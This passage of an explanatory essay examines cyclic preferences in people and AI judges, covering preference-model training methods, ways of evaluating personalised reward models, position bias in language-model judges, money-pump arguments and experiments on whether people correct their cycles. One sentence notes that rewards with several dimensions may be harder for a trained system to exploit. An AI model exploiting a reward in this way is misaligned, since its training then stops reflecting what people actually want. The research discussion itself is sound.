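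They tried the method on summarising texts, with an AI judge. The judge preferred summaries from one version of the method to those from a system trained on a scalar reward in 60% of comparisons. They warn that the two systems used different learned models, so the result does not show which method is better.

Huang and colleagues use their hybrid model for self-play and change the weights during training. In the first round they double the scalar term and leave out the cyclic one, then gradually move both toward their normal weights. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses with those of a reference model, the model trained on this schedule won 41.9% of comparisons after a correction for length. The win rate was 40.6% with constant weights and 38.7% with a schedule that started with the cyclic term.

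Umer and colleagues use the General Preference Model differently. Their system writes eight responses to each prompt. The method averages each response's scores against the other seven on each plane, puts the averages on a common scale, and adds them across planes. It also checks whether training is improving only one plane, and adjusts the weights if so. The resulting system won 56.5% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval, while a system trained similarly with a scalar reward won 41.9%.

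This result is not evidence that representing cycles helps. If a group contains A, B and C from the 80% cycle once each, every response has an average score of zero, so training doesn't make any of them more likely. The cycle affects training only when some responses become more common than others, as in self-play. The system won 44.2% of comparisons with one plane, which is enough to represent a cycle. Most of the gain came from going to three planes, and Umer and colleagues attribute it to rewards with several dimensions being harder to exploit. An AI judge made these comparisons too.

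Zhang, Yu and colleagues handle several criteria at once, each of which may have its own cycles. They look for a system that does as well as possible on its worst criterion against rivals similar to the original model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, their method scored 49.2, compared with 42.5 for a method that combines the criteria into one score. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, a simpler version that used one overall judgment scored 38.2, slightly better than the full method's 37.6.

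They found that an AI judge's preferences contained fewer cycles when it assessed each item on a checklist separately than when it gave one overall verdict, though some cycles remained. If a person's choices between flats form a cycle, a modeller could likewise ask them to compare the flats on rent, location and noise separately. If the person ranks the flats consistently on each, the cycle comes from how they combine the three.

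### What a lottery means for one person

Munos and colleagues defend lotteries with the example of a population in which three types of people disagree about three responses, and one type is slightly rarer than the others. Maximizing a scalar reward always selects the same response, while the lottery gives each response a probability near one third. They think the lottery better reflects people's diversity.

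The argument does not carry over to someone who chooses alone, because a lottery among flats gives them one flat rather than giving each part of them a fair share. In the example with A, B and C, whichever flat they get, there is another they would usually choose over it. For the adviser, a lottery with equal odds for each of the three meeting places would be right on a third of days, while checking the day of the week would make the choice right every time.

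Fishburn's theory gives another reason to use the equilibrium lottery. If a person compares lotteries by averaging their preferences over the possible outcomes, they would not prefer any other lottery to it. But that way of comparing lotteries is an additional assumption about the person, and a record of choices between single options cannot test it.

This assumption is also questionable. For someone who ranks all the outcomes consistently, averaging preferences in this way amounts to the most probable winner rule. That rule does not account for how much better one outcome is than another, and it can produce cycles among lotteries, as Munos and colleagues also show.

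A lottery has the practical advantage that its probabilities usually change only a little when a few choices are added to the record. If two options are nearly tied, those few choices can reverse their fitted scores, and a system that always picks the higher one will switch completely. Some variety may also be welcome in small, frequent choices, such as where to have lunch. When choosing a flat, the system should draw once and keep the result, or the same request could produce a different answer each day.

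If the person is available, asking again is usually better. Repeating the same three pairs may only confirm the cycle, so the modeller should ask a different question. The modeller could ask what has changed since the last choice, which would reveal the adviser's timetable, or could offer A, B and C together and have the person pick one. That pick is direct evidence about the choice the system has to make.

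A system can also present several options and leave the decision to the person. A sensible shortlist is the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. If someone's preferences among three flats form a cycle and they prefer each of the three to the other 97, the shortlist is those three. For Subject 1, the shortlist would include all five gambles, so it would not narrow the choice. Showing the options together can also introduce context effects, particularly if one of them is a decoy.

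When the system has to act alone, a scalar reward is a reasonable fallback. In the example, A has the highest reward, and the person would choose it over a randomly selected alternative 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the lottery's pick. Another rule is to choose the option whose worst defeat is smallest. This also selects A, whose worst defeat is losing to C 60% of the time, compared with 80% for B's worst defeat and 70% for C's.

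Neither rule helps with an evenly balanced cycle, where every option has the same record and the same worst defeat. The system can then keep whatever the person already has, provided it belongs to the cycle. If it instead switched whenever the person preferred another option, it would go round the cycle forever. Economists call this a money pump when each switch incurs a fee.

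## Comparing the models on choices they have not seen

A table of someone's past choices reproduces every cycle and slip in their record, but it can't predict choices involving a flat that has just come on the market. To test whether a model has learned how a person chooses, the modeller has to set some choices aside before fitting it and see how well the model predicts them.

### Three sets of held-out choices

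Each of these sets tests something different:

- **Repeats of seen pairs.** The model has past choices between A and B and predicts the next one. Memorising the record is enough to do well here, so this set mainly tests how the model copes with slips and changes of mind.
- **New pairs of seen options.** The modeller removes every choice between A and B but keeps the choices between each of them and other options.
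- **New options.** The modeller removes every choice that involves A. The model then has to work from A's features, such as its rent.

Chawla and colleagues used the second design to compare models that predict language models' choices. They divided all the pairs of 50 items into five groups and predicted the choices in each group from those in the other four, keeping all repetitions of a pair in the same group. If they had divided the individual answers at random instead, most test questions would also have appeared in the training data.

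In all three sets, the repeats should come from later sessions than the training data, because preferences drift. The modeller should choose every setting, including the similarity measure and the number of cases to retrieve, without looking at any of the held-out choices.

The data from Tversky's Subject 1 show how much the comparison depends on which choices are withheld from the models. The table gives new calculations from the published choice shares. In the first row, each model predicts how the subject chose between two gambles without seeing any of the 20 choices between them. In the second, it predicts the choices for all four pairs that include a gamble it has never seen. For that row, the scalar reward is a weighted sum of payoff and probability. Retrieval uses past pairs whose gambles are the same number of steps apart, or the closest available.

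| Held-out choices | Scalar reward | Pair-level retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of seen gambles | 28% correct | 72% correct |
| New gambles | 39% correct | 72% correct |

The scalar reward predicts the wrong favourite in all ten new pairs. For example, without the choices between a and b, a won 26 of its 60 comparisons with the other gambles and b won 38, so the model ranks b first. Subject 1 chose a over b 75% of the time. These errors occur because every gamble won about half its comparisons overall, so one that did well in the missing pair did worse in the others. The scalar reward's log loss on these pairs is about 0.90, much worse than the 0.693 of a coin flip, while pair-level retrieval's is 0.587.

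This comparison favors retrieval, because the number of steps was chosen as the similarity measure after Subject 1's pattern was known. Tversky published shares rather than individual answers in order, so the data also can't be used to test how well either model predicts later repeats.

### What to compare a score with

An accuracy of 65% could be excellent or useless, depending on how consistent the person is and how easy their choices are to guess.

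Retest agreement helps to show how much room is left for improvement. Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability p each time. Two of their answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², but a model that always predicts their more frequent choice is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If retest agreement is R, the best possible accuracy therefore lies between

R and (1 + √(2R − 1))/2.

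The people who judged pairs of AI responses twice gave the same answer 68% of the time. The highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting their choices is therefore between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if they were equally consistent on every pair, and 68% if they always gave the same answer on 36% of pairs and were equally likely to choose either response on the rest. A model with 67% accuracy could be 1 point below the limit or 13 points below it. This calculation assumes that their choice probabilities stayed the same between the two tests.

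A simple baseline is to always predict the person's most frequent answer. If someone takes the cheaper flat 75% of the time, 74% accuracy is not evidence that a model is worth using.

A model with no information about the individual can also do surprisingly well. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of responses in which one met a particular user's criteria and the other avoided them. Gemini-3-Flash picked the right response 72% to 76% of the time without seeing the user's profile. Five types of personalised reward model, fine-tuned from a smaller model, scored between 49% and 68%. One reason may be that the responses that met the criteria were also better in general. Human raters gave them about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and gave the others about 4.4.

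Modellers should report log loss alongside accuracy. If someone chooses A over B 80% of the time, a model that gives A a 51% chance and one that gives it an 80% chance are both 80% accurate, but their log losses are 0.681 and 0.500. The difference matters for cycles because a model can predict a cycle with three probabilities of 51%, each barely above chance.

### The cycle test

Overall scores can also hide what a model does with cycles, particularly if the person has only a few. A separate test counts them directly:

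1. For each group of three options, use repeated answers that the models have not seen to decide whether the person has a confirmed cycle, a confirmed ranking or neither.
2. Get the model's predicted favourite for each of the three pairs.
3. Among the confirmed cycles, count how many the model reproduces in the same direction.
4. Among the confirmed rankings, count how many the model turns into cycles.

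Both counts are necessary, as the table shows. The last row assumes that the person has stable preferences and slips on 10% of choices.

| Model | Real cycles reproduced | Rankings turned into cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 0% | 0% |
| Coin flip for each pair | 12.5% | 25% |
| Copy of one past answer per pair | 73% | 9% |

Copying reproduces most of the real cycles, but it also predicts many false ones, because groups of three that form a ranking usually far outnumber those that form a cycle. Twenty options form 1,140 groups of three. If 23 of these are real cycles, copying reproduces about 17 of them and wrongly predicts about 100 others, so only about one in seven of its predicted cycles is real.

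Copying also requires a past answer for every pair. In a harder version of the test, the modeller removes one pair from each confirmed cycle before fitting. A scalar reward then gets the removed pair wrong because it infers a ranking from the other two, and a table of past answers makes no prediction. A model passes only if it has learned something about how the person compares options.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that simply counting cycles treats a probability of 49% the same as one of 0%. The modeller can measure a cycle's strength by adding the log-odds around it. For a person who follows a three-option cycle 80% of the time on each pair, the sum is 4.2. A model that predicts 51% on each pair would still be counted as reproducing the cycle, but its sum is only 0.12.

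### PersonaJudge: predicting individual annotators

The most detailed recent test of predicting individuals from their own past judgments is *PersonaJudge* (He et al.), in which 32 trained annotators compared pairs of AI responses. In one task they judged which response was more helpful, and in the other which was more harmless. They could also answer "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both, and each annotator made 100 judgments per task, for a total of 4,200. Afterwards they watched a replay of their screen and explained their decisions aloud. A judgment took about a minute, and the explanation about five.

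For each annotator, He and colleagues kept 60 judgments for testing and drew examples from the other 40. A language model received one, two, four or eight examples and predicted the annotator's answer to a new item. The examples were a random sample, balanced between different answers, so the study did not test case retrieval. Each example contained the judgment alone, the judgment with the explanation, the judgment with a log of clicks and scrolling, or all three. He and colleagues tried these four types of example with four language models and each number of examples, which made 64 settings.

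| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33% | 33% |
| Base judge without examples, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Annotator's own examples, average of 64 settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Annotator's most frequent label | about 50% | about 47% |
| Base judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

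The last row shows the setting that He and colleagues recommend. It beat the same model without examples by 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness, and both differences were statistically significant. But they picked this setting after seeing how all 64 settings performed on the test items, so its results probably overstate how well it would do on new ones. After a correction for testing 64 settings, only three significantly beat their base judge on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

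Explanations helped most. Averaged over models and numbers of examples, accuracy on harmlessness was 48.9% with judgments alone, 50.5% with explanations and 45.7% with click logs. Accuracy stopped improving after about four examples.

Examples might help simply by showing the model what the task is. To test this, He and colleagues compared predictions based on the annotator's own examples with predictions based on other annotators' examples. On items where both were available, the annotator's own examples gave 47.7% on harmlessness, compared with 45.0% for other annotators' examples, and 51.5% on helpfulness, compared with 47.1%. On harmlessness, there was no advantage with one example, but it grew to about four points with eight. On helpfulness, the advantage was about four points regardless of the number of examples. An annotator's own examples therefore carry a little information about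 that individual.

He and colleagues also looked at cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged an item. These made up 20% of cases on harmlessness and 23% on helpfulness. Always predicting the majority's answer scores zero on them. The method predicted the annotator's exact answer 36.7% of the time on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. He and colleagues say this accuracy can't be reached using information about the group, but random guessing would reach 33%.

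When the method also departed from the majority on these items, it picked the annotator's answer over the remaining one 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This result is stronger, but it could still partly reflect the items rather than the annotators. If most people prefer the first response, anyone who disagrees may be more likely to answer "neutral" than to prefer the second. Repeating the analysis with other annotators' examples would show how much of the result is specific to each annotator.

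Averaged over all settings, the method did not significantly beat predicting each annotator's most frequent label. It was 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness. The recommended setting is eight or nine points above this baseline, but He and colleagues do not test that difference for significance.

The choice of examples may explain part of the problem. When the model predicted whether an annotator had a preference at all, the method balanced the examples between "neutral" and other answers, regardless of how often that annotator used "neutral". On harmlessness, annotators answered "neutral" 44% of the time, but the method predicted it only 10% to 20% of the time, depending on the language model. Giving the model each annotator's usual answer frequencies would be a simple improvement to try.

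The annotators never judged the same item twice, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody knows how close 58.1% is to the best possible accuracy. The study also can't show whether the method reproduces cycles, because each conversation came with only two responses.

### Reversing the labels

A language model can use a person's history without learning what the person prefers. Wang and colleagues tested for this by giving reward models four of a user's past comparisons, then swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels without changing the text. They used only swaps that reversed the correct answer to the new question under the rules that defined their simulated users. On average, 86% of the predictions that were correct before the swap did not change.

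The models did use the history. With one dataset and one model, including the past comparisons raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new questions was only 53%, so the model had mostly memorised the training data. Wang and colleagues suspect that such models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. Telling the models to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. The share of predictions that changed rose from 7% to 9% on one dataset and fell from 21% to 8% on another.

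Wang and colleagues compared this approach, called in-context learning, with a reward shared by all users and with two methods that adapt some of the model's parameters to each user. Meta reward modelling fine-tunes a few user-specific weights from a common starting point. Their own method, preference-aligned test-time training, uses each labelled comparison to update a small set of weights directly. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, then with a 1-billion-parameter model.

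| Reward | Two user types | Four user types | 120 simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all users | 49.9%, 49.9% | 58.4%, 58.5% | 48.8%, 50.0% |
| In-context learning | 53.3%, 51.9% | 60.5%, 60.1% | 51.1%, 56.0% |
| Meta reward modelling | 69.6%, 70.7% | 59.4%, 62.3% | 58.2%, 57.4% |
| Test-time training | 75.4%, 74.5% | 64.0%, 64.6% | 61.3%, 62.5% |

With test-time training, 78% of the correct predictions changed when the labels were swapped. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the model, why some predictions do not change. Suppose the model starts with a lead of M for one response, and the user's history changes that lead by D. The final lead is M + D with the original labels and M − D with all the labels swapped. The prediction changes only if the effect of the history is larger than the initial lead.

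These results come from two small models and simulated users defined by simple rules. Larger models may make better use of labels, and real people may be harder to model. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found that human judges rated personalised responses as no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, although AI judges widely preferred the personalised responses. Reward models trained on the human ratings correlated only modestly with them.

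Label reversal needs no special data, so anyone with a record of choices can run it:

1. Predict a set of held-out choices from the person's record.
2. Reverse the label on every past choice, leaving the text and the order unchanged.
3. Predict the same choices again and count how many favourites change. Record the changes in probability too.
4. Repeat the original predictions without reversing anything, to see how many change by chance.

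The held-out choices should be ones where either answer is plausible, such as a choice between a cheap flat and a nearby one. When one answer is obvious, such as preferring a clean flat to a flooded one, it is reasonable for a model to keep predicting it even if the reversed record implies otherwise.

A low rate of change shows that a model makes little use of the person's preferences, but a model with a high rate can still predict badly. Reversing every label turns a Bradley-Terry score of r into −r and a retrieval vote of 70% into 30%, so both models reverse all their predictions. Even the scalar reward fitted to Subject 1 does this, although it got every new pair wrong.

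### Cycles that come from the language model

A language model making the predictions can add cycles that don't come from the person. Xu and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to compare responses from three AI systems at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 4% to 8% of prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce.

One cause of the violations was position bias, a bias towards the first or second response. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it affected at least one comparison on more than 96% of prompts. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing the order at random. But some violations remained on prompts where the order did not change which responses GPT-4-Turbo preferred. They were most common when the three systems were about equally good. Asking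 the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of violations.

Newer models have the same problem. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average conflict rate of 4.9% across several judges, with a maximum of 6.7%. Its rates count sets of four responses that contain any cycle, so they are not directly comparable with rates for groups of three.

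A more accurate judge does not necessarily produce fewer cycles. *Taming the Judge* also compared four prompts for the same judge. The least accurate prompt was right 76.8% of the time and produced conflicts in 2.3% of sets, while the most accurate was right 85.7% of the time and produced conflicts in 6.7%. Ties may explain part of this. A judge that often declares ties will look less accurate, because a tie counts as a wrong answer, and more consistent, because a tie can't contribute to a cycle.

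Language models are inconsistent even about facts. Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two US cities had more people. One model's answers fitted a mixture of rankings of the 50 cities. Denver, which is the 19th largest, was 3rd in some of these rankings and 41st in another. The questions did not involve anyone's preferences, so a similar inconsistency in a model of a person may come from the language model alone.

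A modeller can check the source of a predicted cycle in three ways. Showing each pair in both orders exposes position bias. The modeller can also replace the person's record with someone else's, or remove it. If the cycle remains, the person's choices are probably not the cause. Finally, reversing the labels should reverse a cycle learned from the person's choices. If the cycle keeps its original direction, it probably comes from the language model. A cycle that passes all three checks might still come from slips in the record, so the modeller also has to compare it with the person's repeated answers.

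### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared case retrieval with a scalar reward on one person's confirmed cycles. Existing studies cover only parts of the question. Chau and colleagues compared the two approaches on contests between animals and between sports teams. *PersonaJudge* used real people, but it chose its examples at random and included no groups of three options. Wang and colleagues simulated their users, and Ma and colleagues had only one question per user.

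An experiment to fill the gap could use ten options per person, such as ten gambles or ten flats. These form 45 pairs. The person answers each pair twice in each of 12 sessions, with the positions swapped and other questions in between, which makes 1,080 choices in total. The sessions have different purposes:

- **Sessions 1 to 6: fitting.** The models see only some of the pairs. The modeller removes two options entirely, which takes out 17 pairs, and holds out seven of the remaining 28 as new pairs.
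- **Sessions 7 to 10: confirming cycles.** These give eight answers per pair. A cycle counts as confirmed if the person follows it at least seven times out of eight on all three pairs.
- **Sessions 11 and 12: scoring.** The modeller compares the predictions with these answers.

Confirming cycles and scoring models require separate sessions because some apparent cycles are partly luck. If the same answers were used for both, that luck would favour any model that predicts cycles. The threshold of seven out of eight is strict, and someone like the adviser would meet it for a given cycle less than 1% of the time. It would confirm about 84% of cycles that a person follows 95% of the time, but only 13% of those they follow 80% of the time.

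All the models should use the same training choices:

- a scalar reward calculated from the options' features
- item-level retrieval
- pair-level retrieval, with a similarity measure learned from the training choices
- a formula that scores pairs of options without storing cases
- a language model that receives retrieved cases

Including the formula shows whether storing cases improves the predictions, and for Subject 1 it hardly did. The baselines are the person's most frequent answer, a model fitted to other participants' choices, and each model given another participant's record instead of the person's own.

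The main result would be the difference in log loss between pair-level retrieval and the scalar reward, calculated separately for pairs in confirmed cycles and pairs in confirmed rankings. The cycle test would show how many of a participant's cycles each model reproduces, and how many it predicts that are not in the participant's choices. Each participant should count as one observation, because answers from the same person are not independent.

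If cycles were as common as in Birnbaum's experiment, about 32 of 100 participants would show significant evidence of them. Everyday options would probably produce fewer cycles, so the experiment should include both everyday options and options like Birnbaum's.

Retrieval could predict choices within cycles better than a scalar reward and still predict worse overall. On a cycle that someone follows 80% of the time, a scalar reward's log loss is 0.193 higher than that of the true probabilities. Suppose retrieval avoids that extra loss, but its log loss on consistent pairs is 0.02 higher than the scalar reward's because it smooths out fewer slips. Retrieval would then predict better overall only if more than about 9% of the person's choices were between options in such a cycle.

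## Deciding which inconsistencies to keep

A person's choices can form a cycle that noise doesn't explain, and the person may still want to correct it. Students in Tversky's experiment chose in cycles, then told him they were almost certain their preferences were transitive. A system that only predicts choices does not need to resolve this conflict, but one that judges or acts for someone has to follow either their choices or the principle they accept.

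### The money pump

The main argument for removing cycles is that a person who follows one can keep paying for nothing. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates this with an academic choosing among three job contracts. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She prefers A to B, for instance, because A is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract.

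| Trade | Contract she then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | $0 |
| A for C | C | $20 |
| C for B | B | $40 |
| B for A | A | $60 |

She prefers each new contract to the one she trades away. After three trades, she is back with A and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

The argument assumes that her preferences stay the same throughout and that each is worth more than $20 to her. It also assumes that somebody knows her preferences and can offer the trades, and that she judges each trade by itself, without looking ahead. Recorded cycles do not always meet these conditions. Birnbaum's participant S20 changed preferences during the experiment, and Tversky's Subject 1 barely preferred gamble d to a, so a small fee might have stopped that trade.

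Critics have mostly attacked the premise about looking ahead. Suppose the academic knows that the dean will make these three offers in order and will stop if she refuses one. She can reason backwards from the last offer (backward induction). If she held B, she would pay to get A, so trading C for B would leave her with A. She prefers C to A, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second. She has paid $20 once, for a contract she prefers to her original one.

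This defence fails if the dean does not give up. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works because the exploiter is persistent. Suppose the dean will visit on three days whatever happens, and will offer each time to swap her current contract for the one she prefers to it.

- On day three she will accept, because nothing comes afterwards.
- On day two, suppose she holds C. If she refuses to swap, she will swap C for B the next day and end up with B. If she accepts B now, she will swap it for A the next day. She prefers A to B, so she accepts.
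- On day one she holds A. If she refuses, the same reasoning will take her to C on day two and B on day three. If she accepts, she will end up with A. She accepts.

She looks ahead correctly at every step and still pays $60 to end up with A.

Backward induction has a weakness of its own. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, it assumes that the person would act rationally, and would trust herself to go on doing so, even at points she could reach only by acting irrationally. They avoid the problem with decisions in which the rational move at every point ends the trading. Gustafsson uses a pump of this kind in his 2022 book to answer the objection from foresight. With the three contracts, it could go as follows:

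1. She can pay $20 to keep A for good, or decline.
2. If she declines, she can take B for good, or decline again.
3. If she declines again, she chooses between C and A, free of charge.

At step 3 she would take C. At step 2 she would therefore take B, which she prefers to C. So at step 1 she pays the $20 for A, because she prefers A to B even after paying. Yet she could have had A for free by declining twice and then choosing it.

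The academic could avoid the loss by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson replies that the plan requires her to take A at step 3, when she prefers C. Either she acts against her preference or she has changed it, and changing it does not defend the original cycle. Another objection, in the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, is that real people remember what they have already traded away. Memory stops the dean's first pump if the academic refuses to buy back anything she has given up, but she then stops at B, having paid $40 to exchange A for a contract she likes less. In the three-step version memory makes no difference, because she is never offered a contract she has already given up.

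The money pump is therefore a strong argument against acting on a cycle in a series of trades. It is not a reason to leave the cycle out of a forecast, since people may choose that way even when it would lose them money. The argument matters less for someone who picks a flat once and stays there, and more for software that buys and sells on a person's behalf, because other traders can learn the software's preferences by making it offers. It also does not show which of the three preferences the person should give up.

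Even without fees, a cycle makes the academic's final choice depend on the order of comparison. If she compares A with B first and the winner with C, she ends up with C. If she starts with B and C, she ends up with A, and if she starts with C and A, she ends up with B. LaValle and Fishburn (1988), in *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, compare three procedures for choosing in stages and find that their solutions can differ radically when preferences are intransitive. The solutions coincide when preferences are transitive, which LaValle and Fishburn accept as a possible argument for transitivity. If a system acts for someone whose preferences form a cycle, the order in which it searches could determine the result.

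### Whether people correct their own cycles

Researchers can show people their inconsistent choices and let them decide which ones to keep, instead of arguing about what a rational person would do. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in a three-part experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

1. Participants saw rules such as transitivity, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves.
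2. They made 33 choices between gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to produce violations.
3. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Any decision, including those about rules, could determine a participant's payment. To check that people were not just agreeing with any rule they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. Reversed transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose C over A.

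Transitivity appealed to 83% of participants and its opposite to 11%. But accepting a rule did not help people follow it, and 43% of those who accepted transitivity broke it at least once. The table gives the results of the third part, where "consistency" means giving the same answer when the same choice comes up again.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were | Other |
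|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Reversed transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and transitivity, they nearly always changed the choices and kept the rule, whereas they dropped the rule when it was reversed transitivity. This is good evidence that some people regard their own violations as mistakes. A modeller would also want to know which choice in a cycle people tend to change, but Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design the experiment to compare the original choices with the revised ones.

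Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data, allowing for some participants having contributed several violations. Of the six rules in the experiment, only transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives led to significantly more corrections than their opposites. They then repeated the test of independence online with 451 people and found the effect again, though most violations remained. On average, participants who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule.

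Bayle and colleagues also noticed that in two of the three sets of gambles that tested transitivity, one gamble was clearly better than the others. Few people violated transitivity in those two sets, and those who did were probably not paying attention. Some of the 41 violations may therefore have been slips, which people tend to correct, rather than cycles they would have repeated.

A different design gave nearly the opposite result. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used gambles that give people a reason to break the rules. In this set, the same draw determines what all three gambles pay:

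| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who wants to avoid regret may choose Y over X to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They may also choose Z over Y to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and X over Z to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. The regret formula described earlier produces this cycle if, for example, the utility of an amount of money is its square root and each gap in utility is squared.

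Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They let participants review all their choices relevant to a rule together, regardless of whether they had accepted or broken it. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person finally accepted the rule and changed their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person finally rejected the rule and kept breaking it. Among the 237 people in the main comparison, 73% of the transitivity violations that met either definition were intentional.

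Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only violations by people who had accepted the rule beforehand. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the share of transitivity violations that were intentional fell to 43%, not significantly different from half. Neither experiment used many repeated answers to confirm that a cycle was stable before asking about it. A modeller therefore has to ask each person whether they would correct a cycle or defend it.

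People also leave other inconsistencies uncorrected. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people rated how lean some ground beef was, once when it was labelled "85% lean" and once when it was labelled "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of participants. When everyone saw the two descriptions side by side, only 15% changed a rating, and after reading arguments for and against consistency, only 2% did.

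### Reasons to keep a cycle

Peter Fishburn, whose theory underlies the General Preference Model, defended nontransitive preferences in a 1991 survey. In one of his examples, a professor compares job offers by salary when the salaries are far apart and by prestige when they are close. She can give a sensible reason for each choice, but even careful pairwise comparisons may not form a ranking. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, similarly argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases, because the value of a difference need not grow in proportion to its size. Tversky's additive difference model produces cycles for the same reason. These arguments support the claim that a cycle can express considered judgments, but they leave open how the professor should choose among three offers that form a cycle.

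The economist Paul Anand gave a different kind of example in 1993. A dinner guest would take an orange over a small apple, and a large apple over an orange. When the host offers a large apple and a small one, the guest politely takes the small one. The choices form a cycle, but few people would call the guest irrational.

One can remove the cycle by describing the options more fully. Taking the large apple and leaving someone the small one is a different act from taking the large apple and leaving an orange. *Intransitive Choices* (1996), which models the context of a choice explicitly, acknowledges that redescription may remove many violations. But if any difference in context can make an option new, transitivity becomes an empty rule that no set of choices could break. Anand's example is therefore a good reason to respect the guest's choices, but a weaker reason to call the underlying preferences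 cyclic. In practice, the modeller needs to record what each choice leaves for other people, which explains the guest's choices just as the day explains the adviser's choices of meeting place.

Sometimes the comparison itself provides information. Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie argued in 2015 that intransitive choices can be reasonable when people use the options in front of them to work out what an attribute means. Suppose someone is comparing flats by rent and by an unfamiliar energy score:

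| Flat | Rent | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 80 |
| B | 1,000 | 70 |
| C | 900 | 60 |

The person doesn't know whether ten points is a lot, so they treat the higher score in each pair as good and the lower one as poor, and would pay up to 150 a month more for the better score. They choose A over B and B over C because the better score costs only 100 more each time. They choose C over A because A would cost 200 more. Each choice makes sense given what that pair seems to show about the scale. But if the person learns that most flats score between 20 and 90, they no longer have this reason for choosing in a cycle. This justifies predicting the cycle while the person lacks that information, but a system that acts for them should supply it and ask again.

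A person may also have no settled preference between two options. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who counts one attribute two to three times as much as another, without any more precise weight. Suppose someone choosing a flat weights location against size in this way. A flat that scores 5 on both is better than one that scores 4 for location and 6 for size, for any weight in that range. But if the second flat scores 7.5 for size, the answer depends on whether the weight is above or below 2.5. The person has never decided that, so neither choice is an error.

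Such choices can still lead to a bad result when combined. The person might swap the flat with scores of 4 and 7.5 for the one with 5 and 5, and later swap that for one with 4 and 7.3. Their values allow both swaps, but the final flat is plainly worse than the first. McKenzie and colleagues make the same general point, that two choices can be harmless separately but cause a problem together. A system can prevent this by remembering the first choice and treating it as settled.

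### When a useful shortcut produces a cycle

Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues argued in 2016 that the process that produces intransitive choices can also make people more accurate. In their experiments, people watched pairs of values appear one after another and chose which series was higher overall. Participants gave less weight to whichever value was lower at each moment. This discards information, but it also widens the gap between the totals, so noise that enters after the values have been seen is less likely to change the decision.

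A person can apply the same shortcut to flats. Suppose they halve the lower rating on each attribute and then add up each flat's ratings. Suppose also that noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added to the difference between the totals. The ratings are invented to show the mechanism.

| First flat | Second flat | Chooses the better flat without halving | Chooses the better flat with halving |
|---|---|---|---|
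| 7, 5, 4 | 6, 4, 5 | 63% | 91% |
| 9, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 75% | 57% |

In both rows the first flat has the higher total. Halving helps when the better flat scores higher on most attributes and hurts when it scores much higher on only one. Whether the shortcut helps overall therefore depends on the mix of choices and the amount of noise. Tsetsos and colleagues found that people with more of this late noise relied on the shortcut more.

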